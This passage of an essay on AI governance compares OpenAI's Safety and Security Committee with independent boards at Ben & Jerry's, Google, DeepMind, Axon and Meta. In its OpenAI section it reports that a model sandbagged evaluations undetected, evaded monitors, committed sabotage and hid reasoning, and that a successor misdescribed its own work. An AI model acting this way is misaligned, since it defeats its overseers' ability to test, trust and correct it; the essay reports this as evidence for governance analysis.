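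Christiano does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He stressed that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. He thinks a developer can do a lot alone, such as slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about risks, but that reaching an acceptable level of risk would require coordination within and between countries.

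A committee with a member who says this in public is hard to dismiss as just for show. But Christiano also asked the rest of the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and outsiders have very little of either by which to judge the SSC.

### What the committee is known to have done

OpenAI has said that the SSC reviewed the launch criteria and safety evaluation results for its o1 model in 2024. It did not say whether the committee asked for any changes. In 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. As of December 2026, neither OpenAI nor the SSC appears to have said publicly that the committee has delayed or stopped any model.

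The release of GPT-6 Astra was the most serious case so far. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, the first time it had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on August 28. On September 1 the company announced that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so, and that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after first saying publicly that it could not rule out this level of danger.

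To support its decision, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the company gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed remaining problems. Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes committed sabotage without being caught. OpenAI found these abilities mostly by instructing the model to use them, and it saw fewer violations of security rules overall. Still, everyone who reviews a model relies on its test results,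 and Astra could fake some of them.

In this episode, OpenAI's managers could have used a second opinion on whether the remaining risk was acceptable and on what the company's own rules required. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has to halt further development of a model with Critical hacking ability until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It delayed parts of Astra's development and continued others under stricter controls. The company may reasonably have decided that the new controls met the standard, or that a pause was unnecessary for work it could isolate, but the managers interpreting the rule were also responsible for getting Astra finished.

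The SSC may have provided that second opinion, but OpenAI did not mention the committee when it explained the pause in August, when it declared the safeguards sufficient on September 1, or in its safety overview two days later. Under the 2024 arrangements, management should have briefed the members on a release of this importance. They evidently did not stop it, so Astra had at least their tacit clearance. It is unclear whether they voted or asked for any of the safeguards OpenAI added.

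Later that month the company cancelled a model's launch. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the new version was more deceptive than the previous one and sometimes described its work inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and for telling users what it had done. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) noted that the news came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

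This is the best evidence that management will sometimes stop a release, and it should count somewhat against the claim that only outsiders would. But GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so the company still had a new model to offer, and after the Hugging Face attack it had good commercial reasons to look careful. Giving up a minor update is also much easier than giving up a flagship that a rival is about to beat. Christiano had joined the SSC 19 days before the news broke, but nothing in Stanciuc's account connects the committee with the decision.

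A committee that never publicly stops a model may be useless, or it may be so effective that management fixes problems before asking for its approval. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", and the public might never learn of such a request. OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing each year how many releases the committee reviewed and how many it delayed or changed. Those figures would reveal no trade secrets and little or nothing useful to an attacker.

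### Directors who sit on both boards

Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, makes the main criticism of the SSC's position. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the commercial company, and she told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". A director who discusses the company's revenue targets may find it hard to vote for a halt that would make the company miss them. This would be a problem even if all of these people were outside directors, because the conflict comes from sitting on both boards.

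OpenAI can point to several safeguards. As observers on the commercial board, Kolter and Christiano can follow its discussions, but they have no vote and so no responsibility for its results. Under the agreements of October 2025, decisions about safety and security must take priority over financial considerations. Aprill herself thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants, with little control over the business.

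The overlap between the two boards also has advantages. Directors who sit on both know what the company has promised to customers and when, and can spot a rushed launch. Their colleagues on the commercial board would find it hard to dismiss a halt that these directors supported. Separating the boards completely could leave the SSC poorly informed, although giving all its members observer seats on the commercial board would solve most of that problem.

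OpenAI's safeguards give the committee two members with some distance from the business, Kolter and Christiano. But if the committee has the five members listed above and decides by majority, these two cannot halt a release without the support of at least one of the three commercial directors. Replacing one of those three with someone who sits only on the Foundation's board would give members with some distance from the business a majority. Alternatively, OpenAI could keep all five and let any two of them impose a short delay while the committee asks for more evidence.

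Aprill's worry also applies to directors with no seat on the commercial board. The Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's commercial company, so a director who votes to halt an important release may reduce the money the charity can spend on its other work. A director could hesitate for that reason without seeking personal gain, and moving every member of the SSC off the commercial board would not change that.

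## Two objections: such boards answer to nobody, or they are too weak

Aprill worries that OpenAI's safety directors will care too much about profit. Other critics have the opposite worry, that nobody could make such directors consider profit at all. Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that people whom investors cannot remove may badly damage a company and set back their own cause. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

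### Guardians

Fried and Reiter call these people guardians. Guardians can override a company's investors for the sake of a mission, and they choose their own successors, so they are "agents without principals". Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined guardians with investors whose interests clash sharply with the mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Fried and Reiter suggest that a company might appoint guardians because its founders believe that it should serve society at large, that directors chosen by investors will not do this, and that a few independent people will. They doubt the last of these beliefs. A company can measure profit and reward directors for raising it, but it cannot measure benefit to humanity in the same way, so no pay scheme will steer guardians towards it. Investors also cannot replace guardians who do badly. Without rewards or the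 threat of dismissal, the company has to rely on the guardians' own judgement.

Most critics conclude that guardians will do too little, because investors, founders and staff will wear them down. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen but think guardians may also do too much. They use "double trouble" for cases in which guardians harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they wanted. The second condition matters because guardians who cost investors money while advancing the mission have arguably done their job. They find double trouble at Ben & Jerry's from 2021 and at OpenAI in 2023, when most of the directors lost their seats over the failed dismissal of Altman.

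Self-appointed people also control Hershey, the chocolate maker, and Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, without conflicts this severe. Fried and Reiter explain that the Hershey trust supports a school and the Novo Nordisk Foundation pays for medical research, so both need the company to make money. Bosch and Patagonia have missions but no outside investors to override. Excluding these four companies is reasonable, but it leaves a sample of three, only two of which had guardians whom investors could not remove. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that such guardians might work well elsewhere.

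Anthropic is the exception, because a large enough majority of its stockholders can change the Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter think its designers kept this "kill switch" to make the trustees cautious. Investors would probably hesitate to use it if humanity really were at risk, since the public would blame them, but they might well use it against unreasonable trustees. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the guardians can push the company in a direction but "can't go too far". He and Reiter accept that the switch also makes the trustees more likely to do too little, and they expect any company that appoints guardians in future to copy it.

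A review board need not be a group of guardians. If the company appoints the members for fixed terms, they have not chosen themselves, and they control only decisions about models. But the more a board resembles the one Yoshino and Lemos recommend, which selects its own members and makes binding decisions, the better Fried and Reiter's description fits it.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes close to answering to nobody. The commercial company's charter requires its directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues, and frees them from liability for doing so. Fried and Reiter point out that the attorneys general of California and Delaware define those issues to include every action and decision of the committee's members. The committee therefore has considerable influence over how far its own authority extends, although the attorneys general can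 in principle intervene if it neglects its mission.

### The independent board at Ben & Jerry's

Most of what follows comes from Fried and Reiter's account, which draws heavily on court papers. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes they describe, so readers can't assume he is neutral.

Unilever, the consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and became its only shareholder. To get the deal, it agreed to an unusual 11-seat board for Ben & Jerry's. Unilever filled two seats, and independent directors held the other nine. The independent directors elected their own successors, and only a majority of them could request an independent director's removal.

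Unlike an ordinary board of directors, this one had only the powers listed in the agreement. It had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for the essential integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that most of its members reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. It also controlled the company's charitable giving. Unilever kept control of finances and operations, and the right to appoint the chief executive, to whom every employee ultimately answered. The directors therefore had a binding vote on one class of decisions while the owner ran everything else, which is roughly the position of a review board.

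For two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board, Unilever dropped the plan after the directors objected that it would devastate the local economy. The directors more than once considered suing Unilever, but did not sue until after the dispute over Israel.

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s, in Israel and in territory it occupied. Activists began pressing the Ben & Jerry's board to end sales in the occupied territory around 2014. Anuradha Mittal, who ran the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit, became the board's chair in 2018. In July 2020 the directors told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the occupied territory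 and would not renew Zinger's licence when it ran out at the end of 2022.

The announcement also included a promise that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added this against the directors' wishes. The directors told NBC that the statement did not reflect their position, and accused Unilever of violating the acquisition agreement. The promise was also hard to keep, because Israeli law forbids a company to refuse sales based on location. Ben & Jerry's probably could not have left the settlements without leaving Israel altogether.

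### What the decision cost

More than 30 American states had laws against doing business with, or investing in, companies that boycott Israel. At least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. The total came to almost $1 billion, according to Gioino. Zinger sued Ben & Jerry's and Unilever for breach of contract. Consumers in Israel brought two class actions, and the Israeli competition authority opened an investigation. A group of investors sued Unilever in the United States for failing to warn them about the dispute, but a court later dismissed the case.

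Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, and Gioino puts the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. Nelson Peltz, an investor known for buying into struggling companies and demanding changes, advised Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022, and Jope announced his retirement two months later.

It is unclear how much of this the ice cream decision caused. Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, and the headline of a news report that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall in its shares attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. Another of their sources links Jope's departure to a "GSK debacle", Unilever's failed attempt to buy a business from the drugmaker GSK. Fried and Reiter mention the poor results but do not estimate how much of the loss came from each cause. The pension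 funds' sales and the lawsuits are better evidence of harm, because they plainly followed from the announcement.

In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him everything he needed to permanently sell the ice cream in Israel and the occupied territory under its Hebrew and Arabic names. This made him an owner instead of a licensee whose contract was about to end. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors got the opposite of what they wanted.

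They also doubt that the decision was within the directors' remit. The social priorities in the company's documents included sustainability, charity and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and its articles of incorporation described the mission as "nonpartisan". But the same articles referred to eliminating "injustices in our local, national and international communities", and the board's authority over the trademark was separate from its social mission. It is unclear from the documents who was right. A review board's terms should define more carefully what its members may consider when they vote.

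### From lawsuits to new directors

The board sued Unilever in July 2022, and they settled that December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights organisations that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent, which it could not unreasonably withhold. It also promised to buy almonds from a Palestinian cooperative. When Unilever rejected Mittal's first choices, an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, claiming that Unilever had broken the settlement and blocked statements about the war in Gaza. Unilever denied the claims.

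In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign it. By late January 2026, only two of the board's eight members remained, both appointed by the owner.

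Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the 2024 lawsuit and part of an eighth on August 21, 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He held that under the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement, the independent directors had no right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. They could still challenge the new eligibility rules, and the claims about missed payments could continue.

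Five days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it meant to replace its charitable foundation. Mirza (2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*) noted their experience in fields such as civil rights, environmental justice and free speech. Co-founder Ben Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*) that the company had added them improperly. A spokesperson replied that the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's the governance the merger agreement called for.

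Magnum then filed its own claims against Mittal on September 4. According to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026), it alleges that she mistreated colleagues, appointed friends to the board and channelled about $350,000 from the company's foundation to the Oakland Institute. Her lawyer said that the filing intensified Magnum's "pressure tactics" and that Unilever executives had earlier dismissed the same allegations as slander. Mittal is suing both companies for defamation. All of these disputes were still in court in mid-September 2026.

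### Seats and promises

A law student judged the directors more favourably in a note published before they lost their seats. In *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, in New York University's Journal of Law & Business, Van den Hoek (2025) compared Ben & Jerry's with OpenAI and the classified advertising site Craigslist. She found that formal control, such as the make-up of the independent board, protected the social mission far better than contractual promises did. Caps on investors' returns, general veto rights and mission statements gave little practical protection in companies with many owners.

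The history of the 2022 settlement fits her finding, because Unilever had promised payments but the board had to go back to court over them. A director can vote, ask questions and talk to reporters without first persuading a judge. This supports giving outsiders seats on a review board instead of a promise that management will take their views seriously.

Van den Hoek's note appeared in the spring of 2025. Within about six weeks of Magnum's new bylaws, the independent directors had lost all the seats they had held for 25 years. Her ranking may still be right, since the seats lasted much longer than the promises. But the directors' control depended on a rule about who could sit on the board, and the owner changed it. She had warned that shareholders' right to sell and vote their shares ultimately shapes a company.

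The same events weaken Fried and Reiter's conclusion. Their paper describes the directors as fully insulated from investors, yet Unilever handed over rights that the directors claimed to control, and its successor removed the directors. Fried and Reiter acknowledge the removals, but reply that their legality is in dispute and that everyone had treated the directors as unaccountable for more than four years. That is a fair point about the damage to Unilever, but it doesn't explain why the mission failed. Ben & Jerry's ice cream stayed in the occupied territory largely because Unilever controlled the staff and the assets and could bypass the board. Directors with more power might have got what they wanted, at even greater cost to investors.

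### From ice cream to AI models

Ben & Jerry's directors could not use an experiment to decide whether selling ice cream in a particular place was just, but a review board can use tests to help decide whether a model is too dangerous. An AI developer could also require its board to tie every block to a listed danger, such as help with biological weapons, and to name the evidence or safeguard that would lift the block. Members would then have a much narrower job than benefiting humanity, and others could more easily see whether they were doing it well.

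Some of the vagueness would remain, because people who agree on a test result can disagree about how much risk to accept. A member might also vote against a model because its first large customer is an army, and call that a safety concern. Nobody can know what a review board's members will care about in 2045, just as nobody in 2000 expected the board of Ben & Jerry's to fight its owner, Unilever, over the West Bank.

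The Ben & Jerry's decision was expensive partly because the company announced it publicly, which triggered boycotts and state laws. A review board can privately delay a model for a month while staff fix a safeguard. But delaying a flagship model could easily cost a developer more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, especially if a rival launched in the meantime.

Fried and Reiter's points about competition apply best to review boards. If only one or two developers have guardians, they argue, other companies will rush to take up whatever the guardians refuse. Engineers may also leave and rebuild an abandoned project elsewhere. Ice cream makers don't face quite the same problem. If a review board permanently blocked a dangerous model, a company with no such board could be selling a similar one six months later. The block would still help if those months gave hospitals and software companies time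 to prepare.

Unilever's deal with Zinger also suggests a way for management to evade a vote. If the board blocked a model, the developer might license it to a business partner, who would then release it. The board's authority should therefore cover transfers of the model as well as the developer's own launches.

Part of the worry about accountability could be addressed by making each block lapse after 60 days unless the board votes again and gives written reasons. A reckless board would have to defend its decision after two months, but the board could still keep a dangerous model off the market for as long as the danger lasted. Term limits would also help if the company set them at the start. A nine-year limit is unremarkable, but Magnum's looks like retaliation because it came in the middle of a dispute and applied to years already served. Whatever the courts decide about the foundation's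 money, a developer can forbid board members to direct company funds to their own organisations.

Fried and Reiter's paper is mostly about the risk to investors. They write that they do not know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society, and they recognise that AI could be a major threat to humanity. They do not say that AI developers would be better off without guardians. If a vote by guardians kept a model from helping someone start an epidemic, losses to investors would be a poor reason to regret it.

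### Commercial pressure

The opposite objection is that a company cannot create any governance structure strong enough to resist its own need for money. Roberto Tallarita, a law scholar whom Fried and Reiter cite, made this argument in the Harvard Business Review in December 2023, shortly after Altman's return to OpenAI. Because AI companies need such large investments, he wrote, even "creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". In 2024 he added that the state attorneys general who enforce a nonprofit's duties are usually too busy and understaffed to do it well. If he is right, oversight by the attorneys general may only weakly rebut the complaint that OpenAI's directors answer to nobody.

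Gad Weiss, another law scholar cited by Fried and Reiter, described in a 2025 working paper how the pressure might reach a young AI company. Venture capital funds pay in stages, so they can hold back the next payment if safety work is slowing the business down. Large technology companies with influence over the developer can use it for their own ends. A founder the company cannot do without can block safety measures. None of them needs a seat on a review board to do this, so an outside majority would do little to stop them.

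*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, develops the objection furthest. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies gradually give up their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company and plans to raise its profits by polluting more. Each small shareholder may dislike pollution but knows that one person's decision will not affect the outcome, so each sells. Managers expect this, so to keep their jobs they increase pollution before any bidder arrives.

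OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies without large numbers of small shareholders when the chapter appeared. The chapter argues that they had protected themselves against the wrong people, and that the greater threat came from "superstakeholders", the indispensable employees and suppliers who own part of the company. Start-ups rarely have enough cash to pay scarce engineers what they could earn elsewhere, and banks are unwilling to lend to them, so they pay in shares. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, which gave its staff a great deal to lose. Microsoft was both an investor in OpenAI and the supplier of its computing power. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its access to Microsoft's servers.

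Unlike ordinary shareholders, who can only sell or complain, superstakeholders can stop the company from functioning. If a review board votes four to three to block a model and 200 engineers threaten to leave for a rival within the week, the chief executive may ask the board to reconsider. Even members with no shares would then have to consider whether the company would survive their decision.

The chapter also finds a gap in how the Long-Term Benefit Trust is enforced. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company and certain large groups of stockholders can sue to enforce the trust. Stockholders are unlikely to sue trustees for approving something profitable but unsafe, though they might sue trustees who cost them money. A review board would have the same problem if only the developer could enforce its rules.

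Anthropic has since listed its shares, so the original version of amoral drift may now apply to it too. However, a hostile bidder could not take control while the founders hold just over half of the votes.

Commercial pressure makes a long or permanent block difficult, but it does not make every delay impossible. The main evidence that boards will inevitably give way is the 2023 crisis at OpenAI, and the chapter's account of what happened there is admittedly speculative. That dispute was about a popular chief executive's job, and staff who threatened to resign over Altman might not do the same over a six-week delay. Some would welcome one, judging by the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and cancelled the launch of its successor in 2026, when staff had plenty of equity.

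A structure also doesn't have to last forever to be useful. The independent directors at Ben & Jerry's influenced the company for about 20 years before the open conflict began. A review board that resisted pressure for half as long would be well worth having if the most dangerous models arrived in those years.

### Remedies inside and outside the company

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers two ways for a company to reduce the pressure itself. One is to give staff more shares if the company meets safety goals over, say, three years, and fewer if it has accidents. But safety is hard to measure, so whoever measured it would have great power over everyone's pay, and some dangers might appear only after the shares had been handed out. According to the chapter, the most trustworthy judge would be an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust.

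Alternatively, the company could borrow money on unusual terms and pay people in cash. It would not have to repay one kind of bond if it met its social goals. Another kind would turn into shares if the company abandoned its mission, shrinking the existing owners' stake. Both would make drifting from the mission expensive for the people who usually profit from it. But a leading AI developer needs many billions of dollars, and it would be difficult to find lenders who care enough about the mission to accept such terms.

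The chapter concludes that citizens who believe AI is a serious threat should not leave the problem to "private ordering", the arrangements companies make for themselves. Fried and Reiter start from the opposite concern but reach a similar position. They advise regulators not to count on most companies to appoint guardians voluntarily, at least not without a kill switch that weakens the guardians. People who think such boards are too powerful and people who think they are too weak can therefore agree that somebody outside the company should set rules and check the results.

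The White House accord of September 29, 2026 takes a step in that direction by setting deadlines of December 31, 2026 for outside auditors and January 31, 2027 for a review by an independent committee of the board. As of early December 2026, it was too soon to judge the results.

The auditors could meet a need that an outside majority does not, because the members of a review board with more outsiders still all read the same staff write-up. An auditor with enough access can repeat a test or run one that the staff did not think of. If the auditors report before the board committee starts its review, the committee will also have more than management's account to work from.

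The committee's members are directors, so Aprill's worry about divided loyalties may apply to them too. A review deadline also does not require them to stop anything. An accord is not a law passed by Congress, so a later administration might lose interest in it.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could help most by easing competitive pressure. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all put their models through the same tests before release, a company that stops a model for failing one has less reason to fear that a rival will sell an equally dangerous one. Engineers who are angry about a delay would also have fewer rivals to leave for. But this works only if a bad result has consequences. FINRA, on which the authority is modeled, can fine brokers and bar them from the industry. Austin finds that the new authority lacks a government overseer, and without one, a developer that disliked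 its results might stop paying for it.

Neither the accord nor the authority makes an outside majority unnecessary, because someone still has to decide about each model. The case for outside members is strongest when no rule settles that decision. Suppose a model passes every shared test, but an auditor finds that it hid its reasoning from the monitors in 3% of runs, and no rule sets a limit. Management could decide alone whether 3% is too much, or a review board with four outside members could decide after reading the auditor's report.

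Shared standards would also make the outside members more accountable. If they blocked a model for failing a test they had not written, investors could hardly accuse them of pursuing a private cause. The board could in turn warn the authority that a test had become too easy, or that staff had trained a model to pass it, before the next model was ready.

The arrangement would slow developers down. Fried told Gioino that needing the agreement of a trust or its directors can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business, and auditors, a board committee and a review board could add much more delay. A developer could save some time by having all three work from the same test results, with the auditors free to add their own. If public rules ever became strong enough for a government agency to approve each dangerous model itself, a separate vote by outsiders inside the company might no longer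 be worth the delay.

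## What happened to outside boards at Google, Axon and Meta

Technology companies have already set up oversight bodies made up entirely of outsiders. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, created one for its health business in 2016, and Google created its own council in 2019. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board of outsiders until most of them resigned in 2022. Meta's Oversight Board took its first cases in 2020 and still exists. None of these bodies had a binding vote on whether a product could go on sale, which supporters of an outside majority want review boards to have for AI models. But they give some idea of how much outside members achieve when a company adds few other protections.

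### Google's council

Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019), he described it as an independent body that would review the company's projects and plans. Google's written announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), described a more modest role, in which members would offer "diverse perspectives to inform our work" on subjects such as facial recognition. They would meet four times that year, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. The council was advisory rather than a review board because its members could not stop a product.

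Google picked all eight members of the council, including a behavioural economist, a philosopher, a former US deputy secretary of state and the head of a start-up that worked on automation for the energy and defence industries. Thousands of Google employees signed an open letter asking the company to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes them as calling her views "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". Alessandro Acquisti, the economist, resigned. Mobile World Live reported that he said the council was not the "right forum" for the ethical questions at issue.

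Google closed the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it and before the members had time to disagree with Google about anything. The company wrote that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that it would find other ways of getting outside opinions.

The protesters were Google employees, and they objected to one of the outside members. This gives reason to doubt that employees and outside members will naturally side with each other against management. Staff may well resent an outsider who has a say over their work and whose politics they dislike, and the more seats a company gives to outsiders, the more such appointments it has to defend. Google had chosen the members alone. If other institutions had nominated them, Google could at least have justified each appointment by something other than its own preference, though it might still have faced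 a protest.

### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind treated its outsiders much better. When it founded DeepMind Health in February 2016 to build software for British hospitals, it also announced a panel of Independent Reviewers. Suleyman and King (2017) recalled in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that the company had wanted people "who could be angry and critical". It chose nine, who were unpaid at first.

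The panel examined the unit's conduct and published a report each year. It did not approve products before hospitals used them, so it resembled an auditor more than a review board. But few outside bodies have had such good access to information. According to the panel's second report, members signed no non-disclosure agreements and could hire their own experts at DeepMind's expense, and the company's only condition was that they publish annually (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018). Hetan Shah, then executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies working with sensitive data should copy the arrangement.

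The reviewers used these rights to commission a legal opinion, before their first report, on DeepMind's dealings with the Royal Free London, a group of public hospitals. The Royal Free had supplied patient records so that DeepMind could test Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses to acute kidney injury. The day before the report came out in July 2017, the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the hospitals had broken the law by providing the records for this purpose. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the rules on patient data and wrote, "We got that wrong and we need to do better."

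The panel also paid for a security test, which found some minor weaknesses, and a year later it was satisfied that DeepMind Health had dealt with them. It had criticised the unit for doing too little to involve patients and the public, and found that this area had changed most. The unit also agreed to let the panel judge it every year against 12 principles, written by the reviewers, that went beyond what the law required.

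The nine panel members persuaded DeepMind to change a good deal, even though they had no vote. It is less clear how much credit they deserve, because the regulator and the press were pressing the company over patient data at the same time. None of the changes seems to have been hard for DeepMind to make, and the panel never had to tell it to give up a product.

The panel's independence also had limits, which the second report describes. The reviewers had argued that unpaid work was unsustainable, and DeepMind Health agreed to a fee of £6,157 a year. New members would serve for one year at first, with a suggested limit of three years that the company could extend. The panel's chair and someone from DeepMind Health would nominate them, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision. The reviewers also agreed to give five working days' notice before publishing anything outside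 their annual report.

In the same June 2018 report, the reviewers asked what would happen if the parent company, Alphabet, told DeepMind Health to break its promises. Many of those promises went further than the law required, and the reviewers asked, "could this all be ended?" They also asked whether anyone could rely on a statement on DeepMind's website that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". They recommended that DeepMind Health find a way to make its commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

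Five months later, according to Royal Free London, came the news that Google Health UK would take over Streams and its staff. The move did not necessarily break the promise about patient data, but it ended the panel whose job was to check that the promise was kept.

### The armed drone at Axon

Axon's AI Ethics Board came closest to a review board, because it examined particular products before the company sold them. Its members were academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, and they could only advise the company. Axon had created the board and presumably chose at least the first members.

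For several years, Axon followed some of the board's advice. It announced in 2019 that it would not put facial recognition in its body cameras, and the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* calls this the most notable recommendation the company followed. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media after the board objected. Members could publish reports and see the company's plans, and they valued this access because makers of police technology rarely make their plans public. They stayed on the board even when Axon rejected other recommendations.

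Then Axon proposed a drone that could fire a Taser. The board studied it for more than a year under the name Project ION, then voted eight to four against a narrow pilot study in which police would use the drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the members knew the company might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls that a responsible pilot would need. They were starting work on a public report, but Axon acted before they could finish it.

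On June 2, 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a far larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and surround those places with cameras streaming live video. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) found that the board had never considered the drone as an answer to mass shootings in its months of work. The members evidently heard of the plan shortly before the announcement, because they pleaded with the company to pull back. Axon had committed to consulting them, but they had no chance to study the plan. They had also warned the company for years against constant live surveillance.

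Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, denied that he was exploiting the tragedy. He said he had gone public "to broaden the discussion with many stakeholders", according to Security Magazine. That argument has some merit, since a dozen advisers cannot represent every parent and police chief in the country. But he could have consulted the board first and the public a month later.

Nine members resigned on June 6. Fortune (2022) gives the board's size as 12, which fits the eight-to-four vote against the pilot, though some accounts put it at 11. If all 12 voted, at least one of the nine had supported the pilot. That member had been willing to accept an armed drone under strict conditions, but apparently objected to the company announcing a different one without asking the board.

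MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that Axon halted the project as the nine left. The resignations must have added to the pressure, but the plan had alarmed many other people too, so it is hard to say how much the resignations mattered. By resigning, the members also gave up their influence over later decisions. The Markup reported in 2023 that Axon had since bought a maker of military drones, and by then the nine were no longer on the board to object.

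### Rulings that bind Meta

Meta's Oversight Board differs from the other three because some of its decisions bind the company. Meta appoints the trustees of a separate trust, and the trustees appoint the Oversight Board's members, none of whom works for Meta. Users who have lost every appeal within Meta over a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads can ask the Oversight Board to take the case, and Meta can also refer cases. The members choose which cases to hear and decide whether Meta followed its own rules, values and human rights commitments. Meta has to carry out the ruling unless doing so could break the law.

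In a 2026 case, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the members decided that a deepfake of a local politician contained hate speech against refugees. They required Meta, which had left the video up, to take it down.

The Oversight Board's own five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* (December 2025), says Meta has kept its promise to obey such rulings. That is the best compliance record in this comparison. The promise is easy to keep because each ruling directly concerns a handful of the billions of posts that people publish on Meta's platforms every day. The board takes very few cases. The case number of a 2026 ruling on a sexualised AI video suggests that it was about the 21st that year.

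The share of Meta's decisions that the members overturn would be a poor measure of their power, because they look for cases in which Meta may have been wrong. One type of ruling, described in the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, even covers posts on which Meta reversed its decision after the members selected the case. These rulings show that selecting a case is sometimes enough to make Meta reconsider.

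### Recommendations that do not

The Oversight Board usually issues a recommendation for anything that affects more than a few posts. Meta has 60 days to answer and may refuse. Meta had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

According to the five-year review, Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The Oversight Board's annual report for 2024 gives a similar figure, 74% of 317, but also counts recommendations that Meta is still working on and those that Meta describes as work it already does. The share that Meta has finished because the Oversight Board asked for it must therefore be lower than 74%, perhaps much lower.

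Meta gave some idea of the backlog in an appendix to its report on the second half of 2025. The appendix lists the status of 89 recommendations that Meta had finished in that period or was still tracking.

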